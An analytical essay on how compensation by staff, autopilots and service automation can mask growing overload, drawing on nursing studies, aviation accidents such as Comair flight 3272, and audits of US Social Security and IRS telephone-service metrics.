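The last row matters most for detecting overload. The ward has 60% more near misses than in its quiet month, but its nurses are too busy to report as large a share of them, so the number of reports stays at 20. A manager following the trend would conclude that losing two nurses had made no difference.

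Real hospitals show the same ambiguity. Westbrook and colleagues audited two hospitals and found that the one with more incident reports had the lower error rate. Staff at one of the two children's hospitals noticed a larger share of prescribing errors than staff at the other, but the reporting rates did not differ. *Incident reporting systems*, a comparison of two hospital divisions, cites the complaint that these systems lack a denominator because they record how many incidents people reported but not how many could have occurred.

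Edmondson came across the problem by accident in her 1996 study. She expected hospital units with better leadership and working relationships to make fewer drug errors. She picked eight units at random from two teaching hospitals and surveyed their nurses, doctors and pharmacists. Meanwhile, trained investigators spent six months looking for drug errors by reading charts daily, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient-days, counting those that harmed a patient and those that could have.

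The better-led units had more errors. The correlation between the error rate and how well staff rated their nurse manager's coaching was 0.74, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rankings match exactly. Edmondson attributed this to staff in these units being more willing to reveal their errors. A second researcher, who had seen neither the survey nor the error figures, observed each unit and ranked it by how openly people discussed mistakes. That ranking closely matched the error rates, apart from one unit. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial".

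A note to the paper gives the best evidence for this explanation. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors that investigators knew about only because someone had reported them voluntarily, but 0.31, and not statistically significant, for errors that they also found in the charts. If good managers caused more errors, the charts should have shown it too.

With only eight units, though, the gap between 0.79 and 0.31 could be chance. The study also can't show whether open units make fewer errors, although people who retell it sometimes assume they do. Edmondson called that a speculation, because she couldn't separate the number of errors people made from the number they revealed. Later research supports the claim about reporting. Smit and Peddle cite evidence that staff report more incidents where the hospital doesn't blame them for doing so, and the four-trust study by Griffiths and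 colleagues found more incident reports where there were more nurses.

The reports are still useful, because one is enough to show that a hazard exists. If a nurse writes that two drugs come in nearly identical vials, her manager can move the vials without knowing how many other people have mixed them up. The number of reports is evidence about risk only alongside an independent check, such as the Australian audits.

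### Objection forms and red flags

Near-miss reports describe what nearly happened to a patient. Nurses can also complain directly about their workload. In the United States, nurses' unions supply a form for this, often called an "assignment despite objection". The nurse tells her supervisor that she considers the assignment unsafe, accepts it anyway, and writes down the details, such as how many patients she has and which staff are missing. The supervisor and the union each get a copy. The form records when and where a shortage happened, and makes it harder for the hospital to say later that nobody had raised it.

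Published checks of these forms against rotas or patients' records are hard to find, so their accuracy is uncertain. They may understate overload because nurses who fear their managers don't file, or overstate it because a union encourages filing while it negotiates over staffing. A large number of forms from one ward is a good reason to visit it, but an absence of forms is only weak evidence that a ward's workload is manageable.

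There is equally little evidence on the accuracy of NICE's red flags. If staff followed the rules literally, they could raise more flags than anyone can answer. Griffiths and colleagues found that 16% of vital-sign checks were missed. At that rate, a ward with 100 checks due in a day would raise 16 flags for missed checks alone. Staff are unlikely to report them all, so the number of flags depends partly on which missed checks each nurse thinks are worth reporting. The flag for a shortfall in nursing hours relies less on judgement, but its accuracy depends on the ward's estimate of the hours it needs.

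### Does feeling overworked predict missed care?

If nurses' complaints about workload are informative, care should suffer more on the shifts they describe as heavy. *Patient-Count and Perceived Workload Associations With Missed Nursing Care* (2026) tested this at six Italian hospitals. At the end of a shift, nurses rated the pace and amount of work, the mental and emotional load, and how well the work was organised. They also recorded how many patients they had, how many were in isolation and how many needed specialist care. For each of 37 activities, they marked how often they had left it unfinished. The main analysis used 480 shifts worked by 196 nurses.

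Together, the four ratings of workload predicted missed care after the researchers adjusted for the three patient counts, but the counts did not clearly predict it after adjustment for the ratings. This is some support for listening to nurses as well as counting patients, but it doesn't show that a nurse's impression is the better measure. A one-standard-deviation increase in the rating for pace was associated with 24% higher odds of missing an activity, and the same increase in the number of patients with 14% higher odds. The margins of error overlapped, and neither result was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of measures they tested.

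Workload complaints can help a manager decide where to send an extra nurse tonight only if they rise on bad shifts. The study found little evidence that they do. Nurses who reported a faster average pace also reported more missed care, but when a nurse had a faster shift than usual for her, she reported hardly any more missed care. Some nurses may always get the heavy assignments, or, as with the European survey, gloomier nurses may have answered both sets of questions more negatively. The test was also weak, because half of the nurses described no more than two shifts.

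Half of the mental load ratings were above 90 out of 100, and at least a quarter were at the maximum. Managers can't use ratings that are nearly always at the top to distinguish a hard shift from a dangerous one. Complaints from a permanently short-staffed ward could have the same problem. If nurses object on every shift, a manager may not be able to tell from their objections which night was worst, even if every objection is justified.

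Larger samples support the nurses somewhat more strongly. The paper cites research by Tubbs-Cooley and colleagues in ten neonatal units, which covered 11,364 pairings of a nurse and a baby on a shift. Nurses who found the work heavier reported more missed care of all 17 kinds studied, while the effect of the number of babies per nurse shrank. But this study also relied on nurses' own reports of missed care. The Italian researchers recommend combining these reports with automatic records, such as the logged times of vital-sign checks.

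Hospitals can also make complaining easier by setting aside a few minutes for it. Vexler, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici (2025), in *Proactive huddles to reduce missed nursing care*, randomly assigned five wards at one hospital to hold meetings of about five minutes on the morning and evening shifts, and left five others as they were. Each nurse told her colleagues what she was unlikely to finish and asked for help, and the charge nurse wrote a summary. After three months, nurses on these wards reported less missed care than the comparison group. However, the nurses knew which group they were in and rated their own performance, and the trial included only ten wards.

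Much of the help was one nurse taking over another's task, such as applying a dressing. Tucker and Edmondson saw the same sort of repair, but here it left a written record. Such help works only while someone on the shift has time to spare. The meetings made nurses more aware of what was happening on the ward, but this awareness did not explain the fall in missed care. The researchers suspect that heavy workloads kept nurses from acting on what they knew.

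## How automatic compensation keeps results normal until it runs out

A machine can correct a problem without anyone hearing about it, as the night nurse did when she took linen from another unit. An autopilot holds a heading by moving the controls against whatever is pushing the aircraft off course, and a thermostat runs the boiler longer when somebody leaves a window open. This automatic correction, called *compensation*, keeps the monitored result near normal. The machine's owner usually wants that, but it means a disturbance can grow for a long time with little effect on the result, then have a large effect once the machine can't correct any further.

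### A feedback loop with a limit

Suppose a machine measures an error and applies a correction proportional to it. Let d be the disturbance, u the correction, y the error that people can still see, and K the correction per unit of visible error.

y = d − u

u = K · y

Substituting K · y for u gives y = d − K · y, and therefore:

y = d / (1 + K)

u = K · d / (1 + K)

With K = 9, the machine cancels nine-tenths of any disturbance and leaves a tenth visible. Real machines have limits, so suppose this one can't supply a correction larger than 18.

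| Disturbance | Correction | Visible error | Correction in reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| 30 | 18 | 12 | 0 |

At a disturbance of 30 the formula calls for a correction of 27. The machine supplies only 18, so an error of 12 remains.

The visible error rises by 1 as the disturbance goes from 10 to 20, and by 10 as it goes from 20 to 30. Based on the earlier trend, the error at 30 would have been only 3. The error rises faster in the second step because the machine has reached what Woods calls saturation.

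Until then, the correction gives a much clearer warning than the result. It doubles from 9 to 18, the machine's maximum. The visible error also doubles, and someone with a perfect gauge could calculate the disturbance by multiplying the error by ten. But people who regard any error under 3 as normal are unlikely to react when it goes from 1 to 2. A stronger response hides the disturbance even better. With K = 99, a disturbance of 18 leaves a visible error of only 0.18, although the machine is using 99% of its maximum correction. Many real controllers keep adding correction until the error is zero, so a steady disturbance doesn't show in the result until the machine reaches its limit.

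After saturation, the correction stays at 18, and only the visible error grows as the disturbance increases. It helps to watch both because their sum equals the disturbance in every row of the table.

The machine can also stop correcting altogether. If it switches off at a disturbance of 20, the visible error jumps from 2 to 20, which is worse than the 12 left by a larger disturbance while the machine was still correcting. Some autopilots disconnect when an aircraft banks too steeply, which can leave the pilots to handle the whole disturbance at once.

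Engineers treat this as a practical problem. Sconyers, Lee and colleagues explain in *Diagnosis of Fault Modes Masked by Control Loops* (2020) that feedback loops can mask severe faults while correcting ordinary disturbances. Operators may then detect a failing part too late or lose control of the machine. They may also burn too much fuel, so correcting a fault can raise running costs while performance still looks normal. The researchers developed a way to tell faults from disturbances with a chosen confidence level and false-alarm rate. They tested it in simulation, using an autonomous hovercraft as their example, so the work is only limited evidence that engineers have solved the problem.

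### Slow failures in a flight simulator

When an autopilot moves the controls, a pilot could in principle notice and work out that something is wrong. Van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues at Delft University of Technology tested how often this happens, using 20 airline pilots in a moving simulator that behaved like a small twin-engined propeller plane (*Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight*, 2025). Whenever the autopilot made a correction, the pilot's control column moved with it. Most aircraft have controls that move like this, but electronic controls that don't are replacing them in newer models.

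Each pilot faced two gradual failures, once flying by hand and once on autopilot. In one, ice slowly weakened the elevator, which controls whether the nose points up or down, and the nose began to rise. No instrument clearly displayed the problem. The autopilot countered the rise by moving the control column forward, and after 92 seconds the column could go no further. If the pilot did nothing, the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings lost lift.

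In the other failure, the left engine lost all its power over 60 seconds. The autopilot held the heading by turning the controls to the right, but the reading on an engine pressure gauge started to fall immediately.

The researchers told the pilots that the study's purpose was to judge the simulator's realism. They varied the order of the flights and mixed in four others, two of them with different faults, to make the test failures harder to recognise. The pilots talked aloud as if to a co-pilot, and the researchers timed how long they took to mention a problem.

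| | On autopilot | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to notice the icing | 77.7 seconds | 69.8 seconds |
| Noticed the icing only at the stall | 8 of 20 pilots | 2 of 20 pilots |
| Average time to notice the engine failure | 20.4 seconds | 20.75 seconds |

The eight-second difference for icing narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.058), and the researchers called it marginally significant. They detected no difference for the engine failure (p = 0.888). The number of pilots who noticed the icing only at the stall is more worrying than the averages, although it comes from a small sample. For the eight pilots on autopilot, the column had already moved all the way forward by the time of the stall.

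Holding the column seemed to help pilots notice the icing during the flight on autopilot. Two of the 13 pilots who held it noticed nothing until the stall, compared with six of the seven who did not. On average, those holding the column detected the icing 23 seconds earlier, a statistically significant difference. But the pilots chose whether to hold it, so the more attentive ones may have been more likely both to hold the column and to notice the problem.

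Flying by hand did not guarantee that a pilot would notice the problem either. Most pilots noticed because they had to keep pushing the nose down. But two said nothing until the aircraft began to stall, and the researchers think they had been correcting the problem subconsciously. People, like automation, can therefore compensate for a problem without revealing it. Some of the other pilots tested for a problem by letting the column go slack and watching what the aircraft did. This removed their correction from the feedback loop, so the full effect of the disturbance became visible.

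The engine failure shows how automation can help. On autopilot, 13 pilots first noticed the failure from the pressure gauge, compared with seven flying by hand. Van den Eijkel and colleagues suggest that the autopilot freed the pilots' attention, so they checked the secondary instruments more often. The pilots also still controlled the throttle, which may have helped the five who first noticed the falling airspeed.

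Earlier experiments the researchers cite are just as mixed. In a simple tracking task, people at the controls noticed a change in how the system behaved sooner than people who only watched. But in a simulator of large jets, people who only monitored noticed deviations in heading and pitch sooner than those who were flying, possibly because flying took up too much attention.

These results may not carry over directly to airliners. The cockpit was unfamiliar, which probably made the faults harder to spot, but the pilots were probably also more alert than on an ordinary flight. A jet airliner would have warned its crew of problems like these with lights or sounds. The experiment supports only the limited conclusion that automatic correction can delay detection of a fault when the correction is the main clue to it, and that a good gauge can remove this disadvantage.

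### The crash of Comair flight 3272

A real crew had much less time to work out what was happening. On 9 January 1997, a Comair turboprop on its way to Detroit crashed near Monroe, Michigan, killing all 29 people on board. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Uncontrolled Collision with Terrain* (1998), a thin, rough layer of ice had probably built up on the wings during the descent, and the pilots may not have been able to see it. The aircraft's performance had been getting worse for four and a half to five minutes while the autopilot was flying.

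Air traffic control had told the crew to slow to 150 knots and then turn left. During the turn, the aircraft began to roll left faster than the autopilot's settings called for, so the autopilot turned the control wheel to the right. For 14 seconds, the aircraft kept rolling left while the wheel turned right. The bank then passed 45 degrees, the autopilot's limit, and the autopilot disconnected. Without its correction, the aircraft rolled almost upside down. The pilots moved the controls against the roll within a second but could not recover.

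The clues were subtle. Until about eight seconds before the autopilot disconnected, the wheel had moved no more than 10 degrees and the bank had not exceeded 30 degrees, only slightly more than normal for such a turn. During the last few seconds, the captain was also drawing the first officer's attention to the low airspeed. The NTSB concluded that if the pilots had been flying by hand, they would probably have felt the force needed to stop the roll and sped up or done something else to stay in control. Holding the wheel lightly with the autopilot on would have made them more likely to notice it turning, but they still couldn't have felt the force building up.

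Nobody can test what the crew would have done. Masking was also only part of the explanation. The autopilot appeared to work normally, and the NTSB named failures by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, as the probable cause. The FAA had not set adequate standards for flying in ice or adequate minimum speeds, and had not ensured that airlines adopted an approved de-icing procedure. The crew's decision to fly slowly with the flaps retracted and Comair's unclear guidance on airspeed also contributed. A year before the crash, FAA staff had recognised in a draft report that an autopilot could mask the feel of icing, but the FAA office responsible apparently did not accept the report's conclusions.

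Another crew flying the same type of aircraft in ice, on Westair flight 7233, felt a shudder and switched off the autopilot themselves. The aircraft rolled from side to side and dropped 600 feet below its assigned altitude, but the pilots regained control. Having their hands on the wheel when the rolling started probably helped. But they said they had also turned on the wing de-icing equipment, so the different outcome can't be credited to switching off the autopilot alone.

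After the Comair crash, the NTSB recommended that crews of turboprop airliners turn off the autopilot whenever they turn on the anti-ice systems. By 2009 the FAA had not made this a general rule, according to AIN's *As winter nears, turn off autopilot in icing*. The article quotes FAA advice that pilots consider switching the autopilot off from time to time to feel how the aircraft handles or, if they are too busy, watch the autopilot closely for unusual corrections. An airline pilot told AIN that a ban could backfire, because flying in ice can be very hard work and the autopilot is there to help. The Delft results give some support to both sides, since more pilots missed the icing with the autopilot on, but two missed it while flying by hand.

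### Poor feedback or too much automation?

Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation* (published in a Royal Society journal in 1990), argues that autopilots were capable enough to take over the work but not to keep the crew informed about it. Designers had little reason to add this feedback, because the autopilot could do its job without it. Norman does not blame automation itself. Accident rates had fallen as aircraft became more automated, and most people credited automation for this.

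One of his examples is a China Airlines 747 that slowly lost power in its outer right engine in 1985. The autopilot compensated until it could no longer keep the plane stable. The crew had no time to work out what was wrong before the aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet. They recovered, but the plane was badly damaged.

On another flight, an autopilot was compensating for a fuel leak that had made one wing lighter. The second officer noticed that one tank was losing fuel even though all the engines were drawing from another, and told the captain. The captain sent him to look at the wing from the cabin, then saw that the control wheel had turned to the right. When the crew switched off the autopilot, the plane began to roll. By the time they had confirmed the leak, the fuel was about 2,000 pounds out of balance.

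Norman imagines the captain handing the controls to the first officer instead of an autopilot. The first officer would probably have said something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more". On this view, the captain still would not have been flying, but he would have learned of the problem much earlier because a colleague, unlike the autopilot, would have told him about it.

But a human colleague doesn't always speak up. In the Delft simulator, two pilots who were flying by hand apparently corrected for ice without realising it, so they could not have warned a captain. The nurses Tucker and Edmondson studied knew about the problems they worked around but rarely reported them. Norman describes a commuter plane that crashed on Cape Cod in 1979 after its captain became incapacitated, possibly by a heart attack. The first officer called out that the approach was too low and got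 no reply, but this captain hardly ever replied anyway. Because no automation was involved, the crash supports Norman's claim that automation isn't the root of the problem, but it also suggests that replacing a machine with a person would not reliably solve it.

People can miss information that is available to them. In the cases Norman describes, the autopilot physically moved the pilots' controls, so the crews could have seen the correction. In an informal re-creation of the fuel leak in a NASA simulator, the second officer missed the turned wheel even though he had read the report of the real incident. Norman wanted automation that would comment on a growing correction as naturally as a colleague does. He thought this would be easy to program for one known fault, but that nobody yet knew how to do it for faults in general. He also warned against simply adding alarms, which can become so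 numerous and unreliable that they cause problems.

Crews may not act on alarms even when they sound repeatedly. In August 2024, an ATR 72 turboprop crashed in severe icing in Brazil, killing all 62 people on board. The 2026 final report by CENIPA, Brazil's air accident investigation centre, found that the aircraft had repeatedly alerted the crew to its falling performance. A low-speed advisory came on eight times. A stronger alert followed 1 minute 42 seconds before the stall warning, and another came 13 seconds before it. The crew knew that the de-icing system had failed but did not carry out the procedures for any of these alerts.

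The investigators examined 15,365 flights by the airline's ATRs and found that at least one such alert had come on in 10.9% of them, a higher rate than at other operators. The pilots had become used to the alerts. The airline also had the flight data, but CENIPA found no evidence that managers had systematically acted on it. The crew made other serious errors, so a better response to the alerts might not have saved the flight. Still, the case shows that displaying a problem is not enough if people have learned that nothing usually follows from it.

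### Compensation and collapse on a ward or in an office

Woods and Branlat, in *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail*, use the term *decompensation* for when a system exhausts its capacity to adapt as problems mount. At first, automatic responses compensate for the growing disturbance, and results stay close to normal. Once those responses reach their limit, performance collapses. The collapse looks sudden to anyone who watched only the results, although the disturbance may have grown steadily.

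Woods therefore suggests measuring how much of a system's ability to respond is already in use, and comparing what remains with what current and coming events will require. In the feedback loop, this means tracking the reserve, which falls from 9 to 0 while the visible error rises from 1 to 2.

Applying the aviation evidence to hospitals or offices is an analogy. In a hypothetical benefits office, each clerk handles 10 claims a day and the staff fall 10 claims a day short of demand. Software takes on more claims as more become overdue, up to 18 a day. It behaves like the loop with K = 9, so it handles nine of the 10 extra claims and one becomes overdue. When a clerk resigns, the shortfall doubles to 20, the software handles 18 and two claims a day become overdue. When another clerk resigns, the shortfall reaches 30, but the software can still handle only 18, so 12 claims a day become overdue.

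The first resignation added one overdue claim a day, and the second added ten. After the first, the manager might reasonably have concluded that the office hardly needed the post. She could have seen that it did by checking how many claims the software was handling, which had doubled to the most it could handle. One possible remedy is to show her that number.

If the software decides claims properly during this first phase, it adds real capacity, and people waiting for benefits are better off. The office is not hiding an overload, as it would be if the software only made an indicator look better. But the overdue count doesn't show the loss of slack, so a manager who correctly sees that the office is coping may wrongly conclude that it could lose another clerk and still keep up.

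Kuntz and colleagues found that deaths in German hospitals stayed flat as wards got busier and then rose steeply, which fits the idea of compensation followed by collapse. But people did most of the compensating there, and the study did not measure how hard they were working. If a hospital adds software that takes over more work as the wards get busier, the flat stretch could become longer. Patients would benefit, but managers might get even less warning before the hospital reaches its limit. None of these studies tested this inference.

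The autopilot analogy may fail partly because much software doesn't compensate more when a ward gets busier. A program that drafts nurses' notes may save about the same amount of time per patient on a quiet day as on a frantic one. It adds capacity, but it doesn't respond to a growing shortage the way an autopilot responds to a growing roll. The analogy fits better where software takes overflow calls when the queue lengthens, or where managers automatically book agency nurses when a shift is short.

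Wards also usually show some signs of trouble before they fail. If someone measures missed care, a rise in it can give an early warning that a perfectly level aircraft does not.

Software may also have no practical limit on volume if an office can cheaply run more of it, so the benefits office might never reach the equivalent of 18 claims a day. But if the software broke down, every claim it had been handling would return to the clerks at once, just as Comair's pilots suddenly had to deal with the roll when the autopilot disconnected. The software could also pass difficult claims to people, whose time would then set the limit.

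The Comair pilots had 14 seconds to notice the wheel turning against the roll, whereas an office may have months to notice that its software is doing more each week. Managers therefore have a much better chance of finding the problem and hiring someone before the software reaches its limit. But they also have time to add new work that uses up any remaining spare capacity.

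## When automation changes what the indicator counts

The overdue count in the hypothetical benefits office gave little warning, but it measured the same thing throughout. Automating part of a service can also change which cases an indicator covers. The indicator may then stay accurate but become a poorer guide to overload.

This happened on a telephone line run by the Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays pensions and disability benefits in the United States. In August 2024 the agency moved its national number to a new platform that can hold more calls, offer callbacks and answer common questions with a chatbot. Senator Elizabeth Warren later questioned the agency's figures, and its Office of the Inspector General (OIG) audited those for October 2024 to September 2025. *Social Security Administration’s Telephone Metrics* (SSA OIG, 2025) concludes that the published figures were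 accurate and that the service had improved.

### A two-hour wait that counts as zero

The line received about 94 million calls that year. The agency's headline figure, the *average speed of answer*, is the average time callers actively wait on hold before they speak to an employee. It treated the calls in four ways:

| What happened to the call | Calls | Average wait | Wait in the headline figure |
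|---|---|---|---|
| Automation handled it | 34.7 million | – | Not included |
| The caller held until an employee answered | 9.3 million | 59 minutes | 59 minutes |
| An employee called back | 23.8 million | 109 minutes | Zero if the caller took the first offer |
| It ended without service | About 25 million | 22 to 38 minutes before hanging up, depending on the month | Not included |

The 59-minute average comes from Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report*, and the other figures come from the audit. The first three rows add up to the 68 million callers the agency counts as served.

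The system offers a callback to anyone who faces an estimated wait of more than five minutes. A caller who accepts at once is no longer on hold, so the agency records no wait, even if the phone rings two hours later. An average that includes the callbacks looks very different:

(9.3 × 59 + 23.8 × 108.6) / (9.3 + 23.8) ≈ 95 minutes

The agency reported 15 to 16 minutes. Setting every callback wait to zero in the same formula gives about 17 minutes, so the zero-wait rule explains nearly all of the gap. The 95-minute figure is rough because it combines two yearly averages and because some callers held before accepting a later offer.

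Most people would rather wait two hours for a callback than spend two hours on hold. The headline figure is a reasonable measure of that nuisance, which callbacks did reduce, but a poor measure of how far the staff had fallen behind. In a steady queue, the average number of people waiting equals the number who join each minute multiplied by the average wait in minutes. If the true wait was 95 minutes and the headline figure was 16, the real queue was about six times as long as an estimate based on the headline figure.

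The trend was more reliable than the level:

| Average wait in minutes | October 2024 | January 2025 | September 2025 | Fall from January to September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline figure | 13 | 30 | 7 | 76% |
| Callers who held | 51 | 100 | 19 | 81% |
| Callers who got a callback | 109 | 152 | 62 | 59% |

All three waits fell, so the agency had reduced its overload as well as its headline figure. The headline figure fell somewhat faster than the callback wait, which applied to most people who reached an employee, but the two fell by almost the same proportion when measured from October instead of January. Someone watching the headline figure in fiscal 2025 would have badly misjudged how long people waited but correctly concluded that the wait was getting shorter.

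The comparison with the previous year is less certain. According to Nextgov, the headline figure fell from 27.9 minutes in fiscal 2024 to 15.9 in fiscal 2025, but the audit gives no callback times for the earlier year. Suppose 100 callers each hold for 60 minutes. The next year, 70 of them accept a callback that takes 110 minutes, and the rest still hold for 60. The headline figure drops from 60 minutes to 18, although nobody reaches an employee any sooner. Without the earlier callback times, we can't tell how much of the reported fall came from faster service and how much from more people accepting callbacks.

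### Callers who gave up and callers who met a machine

About 25 million calls ended without service. Many callers hung up while on hold. Others missed three callback attempts or waited for a callback that the agency never made. The agency cancels any remaining callbacks at the end of each day, so those callers have to ring again. A backlog of letters would still be there the next morning, but this backlog disappears overnight. One person who tried five times could account for five of the 25 million calls.

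When the queues are full, callers hear a message telling them to try later. In March 2025, this happened on 29.4% of calls for an employee, compared with about 6% over the whole year. Yet the reported average wait fell that month, from 26 minutes to 20. Turning people away can shorten the wait for everyone else, and callers who can't join the queue don't add to its average. The audit doesn't test whether this caused the March fall, but a manager who looked only at the average wait would have thought the line was coping better in the month when it turned away the largest share of callers.

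Automation also changed what the number of callers served measures. That number rose by 65% in fiscal 2025, which implies that the agency served about 41 million callers in fiscal 2024. Calls handled by automation rose from about 300,000 a month to almost 2.9 million, or by roughly 31 million over the year, which is more than the entire increase in callers served. By subtraction, employees handled about 37 million calls in fiscal 2024 and 33 million in fiscal 2025.

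These are approximations. The auditors did not check the 2024 figures. Until April 2025 the agency also counted each automated response as a separate call, so the automation total for the earlier months may be too high. If so, automation accounts for less of the increase than calculated here.

Automating some of the calls surely did reduce the load on staff. The system can confirm a person's benefits, order a replacement Medicare card or report the status of a claim at any hour, and its chatbot answers 74 common questions. Someone who only wants the address of an office does not need an employee, and automating each such call leaves staff more time for people with harder problems.

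But the agency knows much less about these callers than about the ones who spoke to staff. In its post-call survey, 87% of respondents said it had resolved their issue on first contact. People who dealt only with automation can't take the survey, though they can leave feedback on a website. Between May and September, 3.8 million calls ended inside the automated system before the caller had responded to a prompt or completed a task. A caller who did respond, got a useless answer and hung up would apparently count as served, and would count again if she called back the next day and an employee helped her.

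### Borrowed staff and missing figures

By June 2025 the number of employees available to answer the national line had fallen by 13%, from about 4,700 to just over 4,000. In July the agency began assigning about 1,000 field office employees a day to the phones. The headline wait fell from 13.3 minutes in June to 7.5 in July, and the waits on hold and for callbacks also fell.

Employees who spend the day on the national line do no field-office work, including serving people in the lobby. Managers told the auditors that they were monitoring the offices and had found no major issues. SSA OIG did not audit the offices, so the audit can't show whether the overload had eased or had moved from the phones to the lobbies.

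The Social Security Administration's *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025) reports that the average wait at field offices fell by nearly 30% from fiscal 2024 to fiscal 2025, and that visitors with appointments waited six minutes. This is some evidence against displacement, but it covers the whole year, and the transfers began in the last three months. The average wait also leaves out anyone who couldn't get an appointment or whom staff sent away.

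The question has since become more important. *Dem senators demand answers on SSA field office closures despite Bisignano's vow* (Wagner, 2026) reported that lawmakers accused Social Security commissioner Frank Bisignano of turning away members of the public. *Hundreds of SSA employees facing permanent, forced reassignments* (Federal News Network, December 2026) described permanent transfers that the agency says will improve service and workloads at its teleservice center. The affected employees worry about the effect on beneficiaries.

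The agency also stopped publishing some figures that would have helped the public judge its telephone service. In March 2025 it added 13 telephone measures to its website, including the average wait for a callback. In July it removed everything except the headline wait, the calls handled by automation, the number of callers served and the share of calls answered within certain times. Bisignano told lawmakers that the agency had changed the figures it published to avoid discouraging people from calling.

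That is a legitimate worry, because someone who needs help may give up after seeing a two-hour wait. But a caller planning her afternoon would probably like to know about it. The agency kept collecting the callback times, which is how the auditors got them, so its managers could still see the delay, but Congress and the public could not.

Warren's staff had avoided this problem by calling the line themselves. They waited an average of 105 minutes to reach someone without a callback, and many of their calls dropped. The agency's records for June show an average wait of 64.5 minutes for callers who stayed on hold, so the staff's sample may have overstated the typical wait. It was still closer to those callers' experience than the headline figure of 13.3 minutes.

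### How the tax service can answer 21% of calls and score 73%

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, has a similar problem with a percentage. Its official measure, called *level of service*, covers about 30 of its roughly 100 telephone lines. In simplified form, it is:

level of service = calls answered by staff / (calls answered by staff + callers who gave up in the queue)

The full formula also counts recorded information messages as answered calls, and it counts some busy signals and disconnections as failures. It leaves out people who hang up before joining the queue and people whose call ends with a *voicebot*, an automated system they talk to.

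In the 2026 filing season, when most Americans submit their tax returns, the level of service on IRS phone lines was 73%, but staff answered 21% of all calls to the same lines, according to the National Taxpayer Advocate's *Objectives Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The Advocate leads an independent office within the IRS that helps taxpayers and reports to Congress.

An invented line with 100 calls a year shows how automation can raise the score:

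| | First year | After more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that never join the queue for staff | 70 | 80 |
| Calls that staff answer | 22 | 16 |
| Callers who give up in the queue | 8 | 4 |
| Level of service | 73% | 80% |
| Share of all calls that staff answer | 22% | 16% |

Level of service is 80% whether the voicebot solved the problems of the ten extra callers it took or they hung up in frustration, because the measure includes none of those callers. The higher score is deserved only if their problems were solved. If they hung up, the line is doing worse than before.

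The real voicebots took 27.6 million calls, but the IRS considered only 17% of them complete. About 46% of the callers transferred to a person, and about 14% disconnected. Unlike Social Security, the IRS surveys people who use its voicebots. Only about half of respondents found the refund-tracking voicebot helpful, and 40% found the one for tracking amended returns helpful, according to the National Taxpayer Advocate's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* (2025).

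The IRS has had more success with other kinds of automation. About 98% of individual returns arrived electronically in the 2026 season, and most went through without trouble. Taxpayers used the online refund tracker about 346 million times, according to the IRS's *National Taxpayer Advocate issues mid-year report to Congress* (2026). Even if only a small fraction of those uses replaced a phone call, the IRS received far fewer calls than it would have without the tracker.

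The 21% figure includes voicebot calls in the total, so a call that the voicebot fully resolved counts as one that staff failed to answer. Without voicebot calls, staff answered 59% of calls to the same lines. If calls transferred from a voicebot to a person are counted twice in the total, 21% is also too low.

The share of calls answered can change when the total is counted differently, even if staff answer the same number. In the *Fiscal Year 2026 Objectives Report to Congress* (2025), the National Taxpayer Advocate reported that staff had answered 12.4 million of 38.6 million calls in the 2025 season, or 32%. A year later, the Advocate reported the same 12.4 million answered calls as 25% of 50.2 million. The share can therefore be compared usefully across years only if calls are counted the same way.

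With the same method applied to both seasons, the official measure did show that service had deteriorated:

| The main lines | 2025 season | 2026 season |
|---|---|---|
| Level of service | 87% | 73% |
| Share of calls answered by staff | 27% | 21% |
| Calls answered by staff | 8.9 million | 6.9 million |
| Average time on hold | 3 minutes | 8 minutes |

Automation had weakened the warning signal but not erased it. Level of service still fell by about a sixth, and the share of calls answered fell by about a fifth.

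The worst service was on lines that the official measure doesn't cover. People who couldn't pay their tax bill and wanted to arrange instalments made 3.4 million calls to one line. Staff answered 31% of those calls, after an average hold of 45 minutes. Another line serves people whose returns the IRS has frozen on suspicion of identity theft. They can't get their refunds until they prove who they are, and staff answered 19% of their 2.4 million calls.

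### When a lower score is deliberate

The decline in level of service was partly a choice. The same employees answer the phones and handle letters and other cases. To meet its earlier target of 85%, the IRS had to staff the phones for the busiest periods, and it couldn't easily switch people to paperwork when calls slowed down. In the 2023 season, employees spent up to 34% of their time waiting for calls. The Advocate calculates that they could have closed more than 1.5 million extra cases in that time. The high telephone score had come partly from shifting the overload from the phones to the mail, and some of it returned as calls from people asking what had happened to their letters.

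For 2026 the IRS lowered the target to 70%, as the Advocate had recommended. Idle time fell from more than a million hours to about 333,000, and the longer holds are roughly what queueing theory would predict when an office cuts spare capacity. But the IRS was also short of staff. Johnson and Holtzblatt note in *Will New IRS Performance Metrics Measure Up?* that the agency had said it needed 3,500 new telephone staff to reach 85%, and lowered the target after hiring only two-thirds of them. Its score of 73% beat the new target, so anyone who compared only those two numbers would have seen a success.

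Returns and letters that needed manual work rose from 9 million at the end of the 2025 filing season to 10.5 million a year later. Part of the increase may have come from automating the intake of paper returns, which the IRS now pays contractors to scan into its electronic system. IRS employees could fix certain errors while typing in a return, but the contractors can't, so those errors surface later and suspend the return. Paper returns waiting for processing fell from 2.27 million to 2 million, while suspended or redirected returns rose from 3.4 million to 5.4 million.

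Scanning did not cause all of those suspensions; some involved suspected identity theft or other faults. The Advocate suggests only that reducing the paper pile may have led to more suspensions. But a manager who judged the scanning project by the paper pile alone would have counted any such shift as progress.

### What replaced the measure

In August 2025 the Treasury's inspector general for tax, TIGTA (2025), warned that taxpayers who plan around the published figures may get frustrated and hang up with their problem unsolved. The IRS largely conceded the point, replying that level of service "does not provide information to determine taxpayer experience when calling", as quoted in The Tax Adviser's *IRS should be more transparent when communicating phone service metrics, report says*. But it rejected publishing wait times for more of its phone lines, saying this would confuse the public.

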